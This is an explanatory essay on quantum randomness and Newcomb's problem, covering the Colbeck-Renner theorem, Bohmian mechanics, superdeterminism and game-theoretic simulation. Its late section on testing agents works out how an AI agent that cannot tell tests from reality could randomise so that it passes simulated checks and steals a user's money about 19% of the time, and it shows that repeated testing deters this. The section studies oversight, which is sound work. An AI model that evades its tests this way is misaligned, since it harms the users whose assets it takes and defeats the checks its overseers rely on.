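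Real equipment can't lower the limit on a predictor's accuracy to 50%. If the measured correlations are 98% as strong as perfect ones, the best number of settings is eight, which gives a limit of about 65.5%. That would still allow the extra information to settle 31% of outcomes completely, while a Newcomb chooser can tolerate only 0.1%. Excluding even 0.1% would take perfect equipment and more than 1,200 settings on each side. So a chooser who relies on the theorem is taking quantum theory's success elsewhere as evidence that the theory is exactly right.

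### From entangled pairs to a single photon

The usual quantum coin is a single photon sent at a half-silvered mirror, and it has no entangled partner. To cover this case, Colbeck and Renner add another measurement that splits the possible results into many equally likely ones. They then treat the measuring device as entangled with the photon and its surroundings, and apply the argument about entangled pairs to the device.

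In *Completely real?* (2020), Hermens accepts versions of the result for entangled pairs but finds no satisfactory proof for single systems. He argues that extending the result to single systems relies on an unstated assumption about how a more complete theory would have to represent unitary evolution. He also reports that Landsman counted at least four further technical assumptions in *On the Colbeck-Renner Theorem* (2015). In *An impossibility theorem for Parameter Independent hidden variable theories* (2016), Leegwater also found gaps but believed he could fill them. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (Del Santo and Gisin) listed it among the disputes about the Colbeck-Renner theorem.

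A cautious chooser can avoid the dispute by measuring one half of an entangled pair and keeping the other half locked up.

Abbott and colleagues recommend entangled pairs for a different reason. They rely on Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker's theorem that measurements can't all have predetermined results if each result is independent of what else the experimenter measures with it. The theorem applies only to systems with at least three distinguishable states. A photon at a mirror has two, but a pair of photons has four. The argument fails if hidden variables make a result depend on the other measurements, and Abbott and colleagues assume that none do.

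### What counts as a free choice

Most criticism of Colbeck and Renner concerns their third assumption, free choice. Suppose Alice's setting can instantly influence Bob's distant outcome through some hidden variable. Someone who knew the hidden variable and saw Bob's outcome could then infer something about Alice's setting. The setting would be correlated with events outside its future light cone, which Colbeck and Renner's definition of free choice does not allow. They accept that theories with such influences therefore violate free choice.

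Ghirardi and Romano (2013), in *About possible extensions of quantum theory*, object that Alice is fully free in such a theory, since she can pick any setting she likes, even though her choice then has a distant effect. In their view, freedom requires only that the setting be independent of the particles' earlier state. They think Colbeck and Renner's condition also bans faster-than-light influence. They describe a simple model that reproduces the quantum statistics and leaves the experimenters free, yet would let anyone with access to its hidden variable make better predictions.

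Colbeck and Renner (2013), in *A short note on the concept of free choice*, reply that a choice is free if it is correlated only with things it could have caused. They add that John Bell understood free variables in the same way. But if influences can travel faster than light, Alice's choice could have caused Bob's outcome, so by this definition her choice may be free even if the two are correlated. The reply therefore works only for someone who already believes that causes cannot act faster than light.

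Leegwater therefore makes the ban an explicit assumption, "parameter independence", which means that a distant setting makes no difference to the odds here, even for someone who knows the hidden variable. He then proves that any added variable that changes the quantum odds, even slightly, must violate this condition. *Is the quantum state real?* (2014) also prefers to assume parameter independence directly, because Colbeck and Renner's version of free choice is at least partly an assumption about locality.

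The restated theorem still implies that a predictor could foresee quantum coins only by violating relativity as we know it. If the predictor knows a variable that improves on the quantum odds, those improved odds depend on the measurement setting someone chooses far away. By comparing enough outcomes with what it knows, the predictor could work out that setting and so receive a message faster than light.

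Another objection is that people's free choices are correlated with their past. *Ontological Models in Quantum Mechanics* (2014) gives the example of voters, who choose freely in a secret ballot even though their histories influence how they vote. This objection is weaker, because the proof requires only that experimenters have some way of picking settings that are uncorrelated with the past. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) goes further and gives up the strong form of free choice, which allows it to propose a deterministic extension of quantum theory with better predictions.

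Colbeck and Renner note that a device that could guess experimenters' choices in advance would refute their assumption. A perfect Newcomb predictor would be such a device, so the theorem alone can't show that one is impossible. If we accept the other assumptions, the theorem does show that a predictor has no useful information about a quantum coin if there is any way of choosing settings that it has no information about.

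### Collapse and many worlds

On the collapse view, a measurement turns several possible outcomes into one, and nothing beforehand determines which. Colbeck and Renner's second assumption allows for collapse, since it applies only to microscopic processes over short times. In the best-known physical model of collapse, which Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber published in 1986, a particle's spread-out wave contracts spontaneously about once in several hundred million years. A detector contains so many particles that one particle's wave contracts almost at once, and the others' waves contract with it. The time and place of each contraction are random, and no earlier fact in the model would let anyone calculate them.

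A predictor can't foresee the result of a quantum coin because the result doesn't exist until the photon's path is detected. But if the photon has already met the mirror, the predictor could produce the result early by detecting the path without absorbing the photon. The chooser's detector would then give the same result. The chooser can prevent this by producing the photon only after the predictor has committed to a prediction.

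Gilch admits that if only one outcome of a quantum coin flip will occur, an Omega that is simply stipulated to know the future can know which one.

In the many-worlds interpretation, a predictor with complete knowledge knows that all four results of the two tosses will occur, each in its own branch with a weight of one quarter. But it has to fill the box or leave it empty before the branches separate, so its decision is the same in all of them. The best it can do is fill the box and be right in three of the four branches, just like a predictor that knows only the odds.

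More knowledge can't help the predictor foresee the coin's result, because it isn't missing any. Stipulating that the predictor is always right leads to a contradiction unless the box's contents can differ between branches. To be right in both branches, it would have to make the contents depend on the coin's result, which is a different method from foreseeing that result. When the predictor acts, there is only one world, and both later versions of the chooser will look back on it as their own past. This answers one reader's objection that what matters is getting the most money in this world, whatever happens in the other branches.

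### Bohmian mechanics

In Bohmian mechanics, every particle has a definite position at all times, and a wave guides its motion. The positions determine every measurement outcome, so a quantum coin is as deterministic as a pseudorandom generator, with the starting position as its seed.

In a simplified case, a particle travels along a line towards a barrier that lets half of its wave through. Paths in this one-dimensional case can't cross, so the particle gets through if it starts in the front half of the wave and bounces back if it starts in the rear half. The predictor only has to find out which half the particle starts in.

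But the predictor would have to measure the position, and the measurement changes the wave. If it finds the particle in the front half, a new, shorter wave then guides the particle. The barrier splits this wave roughly evenly too, so the predictor still has only about an even chance of guessing the outcome. In 1992, Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì showed that nobody inside a typical Bohmian universe can know more about any particle's position than the wave's probabilities allow.

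Ghirardi and Romano regard this inaccessibility as essential. The wave connects distant particles, so anyone who could control their positions could send messages faster than light. *Peaceful Coexistence* (2017) notes that theorems like Colbeck and Renner's do not rule out the theory, also called pilot-wave theory, because it violates parameter independence. The theory therefore contains the extra information that Colbeck and Renner wanted to rule out, but no predictor inside the universe can access it.

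A predictor could still foresee the coin in two ways. It could be outside the universe and read the particles' positions directly, as the programmer of a simulation could. Or it could use matter that doesn't follow the usual quantum probabilities, though nobody has found any. Antony Valentini has argued since the early 1990s that these probabilities hold only because particles have settled into them, much as a gas settles into an even temperature. If some particles from the early universe never settled, a predictor could use them to measure other particles more precisely than quantum theory allows.

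### Superdeterminism

In a superdeterministic theory, common causes in the distant past determine both the experimenters' settings and the particles' outcomes, and correlate the two. Such a theory can match the results of Bell tests without faster-than-light influences because no setting is free in Colbeck and Renner's sense.

Bell considered the possibility that the measurement settings might share hidden causes with the outcomes, even if the settings came from radioactive devices in shielded boxes, Swiss lottery machines or physicists who seem to have free will. He called this "even more mind boggling" than causes that travel faster than light. He expected a serious theory to treat even a computer's pseudorandom numbers as free enough for this purpose, though he had no proof. Abner Shimony, Michael Horne and John Clauser saw no reason to worry about such hidden causes unless someone proposes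 a specific link, since the same suspicion would undermine every experiment.

Physicists can weaken the assumption of free choice, but they still need a similar one. Del Santo and Gisin note that an arbitrarily small amount of independence between settings and hidden causes is enough to derive Bell-type limits. Newer experiments with three separate particle sources need no choice of settings, but physicists have to assume that the sources are independent of each other.

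Even if superdeterminism is true, a predictor may not be able to foresee the coin. It would need to know the hidden causes and the laws that connect them to the outcome, and it would have to finish the calculation in time. Suppose it fills the box at ten and the chooser tosses the coin at eleven. If nothing travels faster than light, events up to a light-hour away at ten can affect the toss. That region is wider than the orbit of Jupiter, and at ten the predictor can't have seen what is happening in most of it. Under ordinary determinism, it would have to guess the rest. Superdeterminism could help if its built-in correlations allowed the predictor to infer distant events from nearby ones, but nobody has a worked-out theory of how to do this.

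### Whether dice would do

Gilch allows for dice that aren't quantum, but Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* that ordinary dice are quantum. They claim that every successful use of probability to describe physical randomness goes back to quantum fluctuations that collisions have amplified.

They model various systems as gases of colliding balls. Quantum theory doesn't allow a ball's position and sideways momentum to be exact together, so it is slightly uncertain how far off-centre the next collision will be. Each collision magnifies the uncertainty. If a ball has radius r and travels a distance l between collisions, an initial uncertainty Δb grows after n collisions to

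Δb × (1 + 2l/r)ⁿ.

When billiard balls with a radius of 2.9 centimetres travel a metre between collisions, each collision multiplies the uncertainty in a ball's position by about 70. Once that uncertainty exceeds the radius of a ball, it is uncertain which ball will be hit next.

| System | Initial quantum uncertainty, in metres | Collisions before it dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Air | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | Fewer than 1 |
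| Water at body temperature | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fewer than 1 |
| Billiards | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 25 |

In air, the initial uncertainty is about 18 times the radius of a molecule. By these figures, an air molecule collides roughly every billionth of a second, so even a perfect scan would become useless for predicting individual molecules almost immediately. A predictor could still forecast averages such as the pressure in the room. Thermal noise would therefore work well for the chooser if each bit depends on fine molecular detail. Many hardware generators use the thermal motion of electrons in a circuit. Albrecht and Phillips did not calculate this case, but their reasoning suggests a similar result.

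A game of billiards is less reliable. After two collisions the quantum uncertainty is only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ metres, far smaller than an atom. A predictor that knew every position to within a micrometre would still fail by the third collision because of measurement error. From the third collision to the eighth, the limits of the predictor's instruments protect the chooser, and quantum uncertainty does so only after that. A die that bounces just a few times has the same weakness, unless the throw itself is unpredictable.

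Albrecht and Phillips trace the uncertainty in a coin toss to the nerves of the person tossing it. The timing of human nerve signals varies by about a millisecond, which they attribute to molecules jostled by the surrounding water. In their example, the hand moves at 5 metres per second and the flick adds another 5, so the variation in timing changes the length of the flight by about 0.7 milliseconds. A coin one centimetre wide would spin more than 600 times per second, so its total rotation would vary by about half a turn, enough to change heads to tails.

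These numbers are for a very violent toss, since a coin leaving the hand at 10 metres per second would rise about five metres. If the hand and the flick each contribute 1 metre per second, the coin rises 20 centimetres. A coin 2.4 centimetres wide would then spin about 53 times per second, and its number of turns would vary by only about 0.04. For most such tosses, nerve timing alone wouldn't change the result. The strength of the flick also varies, perhaps for similar reasons, but Albrecht and Phillips leave that out of the calculation. They admit that they have probably neglected significant factors and offer the estimate only as a plausibility argument.

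Albrecht and Phillips also admit that they can't check every case, and that a single counterexample would refute their general claim. The physicist Sean Carroll suggested a possible counterexample, a bet on the millionth digit of pi. The digit doesn't depend on quantum physics, yet a bettor who doesn't know it can sensibly treat all ten values as equally likely. Albrecht and Phillips answer that the bet is fair only if someone picked the digit's position without regard to its value, and that quantum noise in the nervous system or a roulette wheel provides this independence.

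A quantum origin isn't enough to make a chooser unpredictable. A generator's seed or a position in pi is useless to the chooser if the predictor sees it before filling the box, even if it was chosen by rolling dice.

A quantum origin is also not always necessary. Albrecht and Phillips set aside probabilities that merely describe a person's state of mind, but a chooser can benefit from a predictor's ignorance whatever its cause. Against a predictor with ordinary instruments, a vigorous throw of the dice after the box is closed works as well as a photon. The photon is safer against a predictor that can measure every muscle and surface to the limits of physics, because a few bounces may not be enough to make the dice unpredictable.

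## Defeating a randomising chooser without foreseeing the coin

A predictor that can't foresee how a quantum coin will land still decides what goes into the opaque box. It can choose the contents to make randomising a bad strategy. To do this, it only needs to foresee that the chooser will toss a coin.

### Nozick's rule

In the first endnote of Nozick's original 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the chooser to randomise consciously, for example by flipping a coin or letting the choice depend on whether the next object they see is blue.

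Under this rule, a chooser who follows the two-toss plan gets nothing three times in four and $1,000 otherwise, an average of $250. Plain one-boxing earns $1,000,000, and even plain two-boxing earns $1,000. A quantum coin does no better than a pseudorandom generator here, because the predictor reacts to the plan and doesn't need to know how the tosses will land.

The predictor does have to detect the plan. Suppose it detects a randomiser with probability t, otherwise fills the box, and never mistakes a plain one-boxer for a randomiser. If the device selects both boxes with probability q, the chooser gains an average of $1,000q and loses an average of $1,000,000t. The two-toss plan, where q is one in four, therefore pays only if t is below one in 4,000. That limit is four times stricter than the one for a predictor that might read the coin, because the chooser loses the million whenever the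 plan is detected, but loses it to a coin reading only when the device selects both boxes.

A reader of *Cheating Omega* suggested a strict version of the rule, in which the box stays empty unless the chooser one-boxes with probability 1. Another reader objected that nobody could meet this condition, since a chooser might die before deciding. The requirement was then lowered to 99.95%, but a chooser could still two-box 0.05% of the time and gain an average of 50 cents.

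### The proportional rule

A milder rule makes the penalty depend on how likely the chooser is to two-box. In one version, proposed in a comment under the post, the predictor calculates that probability and removes that share of the money from the opaque box. In another, also proposed in a comment, the predictor fills the box 75% of the time for a chooser who one-boxes 75% of the time.

Both versions have the same average. Let p be the probability that the chooser takes only the opaque box. The chooser gets the opaque box whatever the device selects, and its contents are worth $1,000,000p on average. The transparent box adds $1,000 with probability 1 − p. The total is

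$1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p) = $1,000 + $999,000p.

This is highest at p = 1, and each percentage point of two-boxing costs $9,990. A chooser who one-boxes half the time (p = ½) always takes the opaque box and finds it full half the time, so the average is $500,500, only about half of what plain one-boxing earns. One comment under the post recommends this strategy but wrongly gives its expected payoff as $250,000.

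The two-toss plan averages $750,250 under the proportional rule, the same as against a predictor that foresees the tosses. In both cases the box is full with probability p, and the chooser adds the $1,000 with probability 1 − p. A predictor that knows only the odds can therefore impose the same average loss as one that foresees every toss, though it is right less often, as the table shows for the two-toss plan.

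| What the predictor does | Chooser's average | How often the contents fit the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fills the box if one-boxing is more likely | $1,000,250 | 75% |
| Follows Nozick's rule | $250 | 25% |
| Fills the box with probability p | $750,250 | 62.5% |
| Reads the coin | $750,250 | 100% |

Gilch worried that a predictor that punishes randomisers would be wrong more often, and that later choosers who noticed its worse record would have more reason to two-box.

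But the punishment can be tiny. The predictor can cancel the $250 gain from the two-toss plan by leaving the box empty once in 4,000 times. If it does so once in 3,000 times, the chooser loses an average of $333 and ends up $83 worse off than a plain one-boxer. The contents still match the choice 74.98% of the time. Choosers who understand this have no reason to randomise, and the predictor's accuracy then doesn't fall.

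A predictor can also follow the proportional rule without calculating any odds. It simulates the chooser once, using its own random bits in place of the coin, and fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. Since the copy one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the box with probability p.

Running more simulations makes this predictor easier to exploit. If it runs three copies of a two-toss chooser and predicts the majority choice, it fills the box 84.4% of the time, and the chooser averages $844,000. With eleven copies, the average is about $965,900. With 101 copies, the majority almost always one-boxes, and the chooser keeps nearly all of the $250 gain. Neal (2026) likewise finds in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that randomising may be best against a predictor that runs several somewhat unreliable simulations.

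### Whether these rules change the problem

Gilch objected that the proportional rule makes a different game, since the predictor may only fill the box or leave it empty in advance. This is a fair objection to removing part of the money, but it doesn't apply to a predictor that fills the box at random, which still either fills it or leaves it empty in advance. In the post's version of the problem, the million is there if Omega "thinks" the chooser will take only that box, which doesn't settle what Omega should do when it thinks one-boxing is 75% likely.

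Other readers made the opposite complaint, that gilch had changed the problem to suit the plan. Nozick's text supports them, because when he restated the problem in Gardner's column, he moved the rule against randomising from the endnote into the description of the game. Gilch used a later version from a wiki, which left the rule out. So the two-toss plan beats the wiki's version of Newcomb's problem, but not the one Nozick published.

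Gilch argues that because quantum generators exist, a decision theory for real agents should be able to handle them, whatever Nozick stipulated. That is a good reason to study the version without Nozick's rule. But a real predictor could also choose to punish randomisers.

Neal's conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem give another reason to treat the two-toss game as a different problem. He requires that the predictor be right equally often about people who take one box and people who take two, and that nothing the chooser knows while deliberating affect this accuracy. The two-toss plan breaks both conditions against a predictor that always fills the box, because the forecast is right whenever the coins select one box and wrong whenever they select both. Two-boxing is then no longer a sign that the opaque box is empty, so the evidential argument against it no longer applies. Neal does consider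 relaxing the second condition for randomised decisions.

### Tampering with the coin

A predictor could also protect its record by controlling the randomising device. Gilch considers a predictor that, after offering the choice, loads the chooser's dice to match its forecast or has an accomplice do so. Such a predictor could always leave the opaque box empty and load the dice so that the chooser takes both boxes. It would be right every time, and the chooser would always leave with $1,000.

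This breaks the rule that the predictor makes its last move before the choice, because here it fills or empties the box and then moves again. Gilch objects that the predictor would then be doing the choosing. Neal rules out something similar by letting his predictor examine people but not alter their thinking, except in mundane ways such as boring them while they wait.

A predictor that corrupts the device before filling the box doesn't break the rule. For example, a seller might load a recording into a quantum generator and give the predictor a copy. The predictor then reads the outcome from the copy, and the chooser's remedy is to use a device the predictor hasn't tampered with.

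### Linking the box to the coin

One reader of *Cheating Omega* suggested that Omega could entangle the opaque box with the coins. The box would then hold the million if at least one toss landed heads, and an equal mass of blank paper otherwise. The chooser would again average $750,250.

Gilch describes a simple way to build something like this, using a box with a vial of reactive substance and a hammer. A quantum event triggers the hammer, which breaks the vial and destroys the money. If the chooser's own toss is the trigger, the contents depend on the result, so the predictor hasn't committed to anything beforehand. As gilch points out, the game is then an ordinary exchange that any decision theory can handle. The causal argument for two-boxing no longer applies, since taking both boxes now causes the million to be destroyed.

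Entangling the box with a coin is harder, because knowing about the coin isn't enough. The box and the coin have to interact, directly or through something else. The box would also have to stay almost perfectly isolated from its surroundings, or the superposition wouldn't last.

Mohan Kalelkar, a physicist at Columbia University, had raised a related possibility in a letter, that the box is neither full nor empty until someone opens it, like an electron that goes through neither slit in particular. Nozick discussed the letter in Gardner's column and asked readers to imagine that the back of the box is transparent and someone has been staring into it for a week. He thought this shouldn't make a significant difference to the decision, although on Kalelkar's view it would.

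The watcher also helps test whether the box and coin are linked. With the hammer, the watcher sees the money destroyed after the toss, which shows that the predictor hadn't fixed the contents. With an entangled box, the watcher's first look settles both the contents and the coin. The coin's result is then fixed before the chooser tosses it, which the predictor could arrange only by interfering with the coin beforehand. Producing the photon after the box is closed rules this out, as long as the box stays away from the device.

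At the end of the post, Omega reveals that it predicts by tossing its own quantum coin and has committed to destroying the universe whenever it is wrong. If the chooser counts only the branches that survive, the two-toss plan averages $750,250, and in the story the chooser takes only the opaque box. This Omega does fix the contents in advance, but it has no skill at forecasting. Its record is perfect because it destroys every branch in which it was wrong.

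### Games in which even odds are safe

Nozick's rule works because the predictor can attach conditions to any payoff above $1,000. A chooser in Newcomb's problem can guarantee $1,000 by taking both boxes, but anything more depends on what the predictor puts in the opaque box.

In rock, paper, scissors, the chooser doesn't depend on the opponent in this way. Playing each move a third of the time leaves nothing to exploit, and Kovařík and colleagues call knowledge of those odds "entirely unhelpful". An opponent can exploit uneven odds, though. If the chooser plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%.

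The same is true in Death in Damascus. If the man's coin sends him to Aleppo 60% of the time, Death waits there and the man survives only 40% of the time. With a fair coin, he survives half the time wherever Death waits. Death can't punish him for tossing it, because Death can only write one city in his book. The seller who leaves both boxes empty for a randomising buyer has more power than Death, since she controls the prize as well as the forecast.

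A fair coin does not protect a chooser who reveals its result. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a game in which only the chooser sees a coin toss. The chooser then announces "up" or "down", and a demon who has predicted the chooser's strategy guesses how the coin landed.

| Coin | Announcement | Chooser's payoff if the demon guesses heads | Chooser's payoff if the demon guesses tails |
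|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Suppose the chooser announces "up" on heads and "down" on tails. The demon can't foresee the coin, but it knows the strategy, so it can infer the result from the announcement. The chooser gets 40 or 44, an average of 42. A chooser who always announces "up" reveals nothing about the coin, so the demon can only guess. The four possible payoffs are 40, 400, 40 and 28, an average of 127.

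Weatherson uses the game to argue that evidential decision theory, which recommends "down" on tails, doesn't always make people richer. The game also shows that a chooser who tosses the coin before the predictor commits must not let the result affect anything the predictor can see.

### Negotiating with an agent that can randomise

Gilch, who was interested in AI systems that might read each other's source code while negotiating, asked how to negotiate with an agent that can use quantum randomness. The simulation games of Kovařík and colleagues, in which Alice can pay to analyse Bob's robot before she acts, partly answer this. If Alice can read the robot's pseudorandom seed, she can use pure-strategy simulation to learn which action it will take. If the robot has a secure quantum coin, she can use only mixed-strategy simulation, from which she learns the probability of each action.

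In their trust game, each payoff is in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot steals |
|---|---|---|
| Alice lends | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice refuses | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Alice can pay $2,000 for an analysis that reveals what the robot will do. In one equilibrium, Bob sends a stealing robot 2% of the time, and Alice pays for the analysis 80% of the time and lends blindly otherwise. Skipping the analysis saves her $2,000 but costs her an expected $100,000 × 0.02 = $2,000. A stealing robot earns Bob an average of $100,000 × 0.2 = $20,000, the same as a cooperating one. On average, Alice gets $17,600 and Bob gets $20,000, whereas both get nothing if she refuses to lend.

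Now suppose the robot has a quantum coin. Alice needs a cooperation rate of 102/120, or 85%, to recover the cost of the analysis, but once she has paid for it, she will lend if the rate is at least 100/120, or about 83.3%. Lowering the rate that far raises Bob's average from $20,000 to about $33,300. Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't pay for the analysis and refuses the loan.

Bob would therefore earn more with a generator that Alice can read. In Newcomb's problem an unreadable coin is worth up to $500 to its owner, but in this game it costs Bob $20,000. He has to convince Alice that the robot has no hidden source of randomness.

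### Partial trust

Alice can get Bob to deal with her again if she has a safer way to lend. Kovařík and his co-authors suggest that she might secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes but more secure banks. She and Bob would each gain 10 if the robot cooperates, but she would lose 25 and Bob would gain 25 if it steals. The robot can't tell which kind of loan it has received.

If the robot cooperates with probability p, Alice prefers the full loan when

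20p − 100(1 − p) > 10p − 25(1 − p).

This simplifies to 10p > 75(1 − p), so p must be above 75/85, or about 88.2% (the paper gives 88.3%). At this threshold, if Alice makes the full loan, Bob averages $29,400. If he lowers the rate further, she switches to the partial loan, and he can make at most about $14,300. He therefore has a reason to stop at 88.2%, where Alice still makes an average profit of about $5,900 before paying for the analysis.

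In the resulting equilibrium, both players again randomise. When analysis costs $2,000, Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always steals 8% of the time. Alice analyses the robot about 31% of the time, then either makes the full loan or refuses. The rest of the time, she makes the partial loan. She averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. If the analysis were cheaper, Bob would send the stealing robot less often.

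A partial loan helps only if it offers a better ratio of gain to risk than the full loan. Alice risks 100 to gain 20 with the full loan, and 25 to gain 10 with the partial loan. If the partial loan were half the full loan on the same terms, she would risk 50 to gain 10, and the threshold would return to 83.3%.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation can't produce an equilibrium better for both sides if the robot sees Alice's move before acting. The robot could then treat partial loans harshly enough to make them unattractive, and Bob could again reduce Alice's profit on the full loan.

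Cooperation is sometimes easier when random choices can't be predicted. Suppose Bob must keep his profits in a password-protected account. If Alice can foresee every random choice, she can learn the password and empty the account, so Bob won't deal with her. If she can learn only the odds, a randomly generated password is safe. Kovařík and colleagues use this example to show that pure-strategy simulation isn't always better for both sides. They also prove that deciding whether mixed-strategy simulation helps in a given game is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no simple test that covers every negotiation.

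When both sides can simulate each other, they need some way to stop. In a design Oesterheld published in 2019, each program skips the simulation with a small probability and acts on its own. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, find that if such programs share a source of randomness, they can sustain essentially any outcome that gives each side more than it could guarantee alone. They can sustain many fewer outcomes without a shared source. For this purpose, a public source such as CURBy may be more useful than a private quantum coin.

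### Testing an agent before trusting it

A user can also run an AI agent in a simulation and hand over real assets only if it behaves. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives an example in which the agent gets 1 for investing the user's money and 3 for stealing it. If the user catches it stealing in the one simulated run, it gets nothing. The agent can't tell the simulation from reality, so it must steal with the same probability p in both. With new random bits in each run, its average is

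(1 − p)(1 + 2p).

The agent's average payoff is highest at p = ¼, where it is 1.125, compared with 1 for always investing. The agent then passes the test three times in four and steals in about 19% of all cases. If the agent uses a pseudorandom generator and the user restores the same seed and inputs for the real run, the agent can't gain by randomising, because any agent that would steal in the real run has already stolen in the simulation, and the user has rejected it.

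The user can compensate for an unreadable coin by testing more than once. With two tests the average becomes (1 − p)²(1 + 2p), which is highest at p = 0, so the agent does best by always investing. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) finds that in problems of this kind, testing deters misbehaviour even by an agent whose aims conflict with the user's. In one of its examples, the agent gets 10 for the action the user doesn't want and 1 for the other. The table applies these payoffs to different numbers of tests, assuming the agent draws new random bits each time and one bad action ends the game.

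| Number of tests | Agent's best chance of acting badly in each run | Chance that it passes every test and then acts badly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 25% |
| 3 | 17% | 10% |
| 6 | 5% | 4% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% |

### Language models as randomisers

An agent with a perfect random device still has to choose good odds and use the device. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that language models were less random after the further training that turns them into assistants, and that they seemed easier for an opponent with a fixed strategy to exploit.

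*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested models in matching pennies with unequal prizes. Without a randomising tool, they nearly always played the same side. When shown their past choices, they alternated or filled quotas instead of making independent random draws. With the tool, every model could closely follow prescribed odds.

When the models chose their own odds, however, they didn't always play the equilibrium. A player's equilibrium odds depend on what the opponent stands to gain, so they stay the same when the player's own prize for winning with heads rises. Some models stopped using the randomiser as their own prize rose, so an opponent who knew this could beat them without foreseeing any of the tosses.
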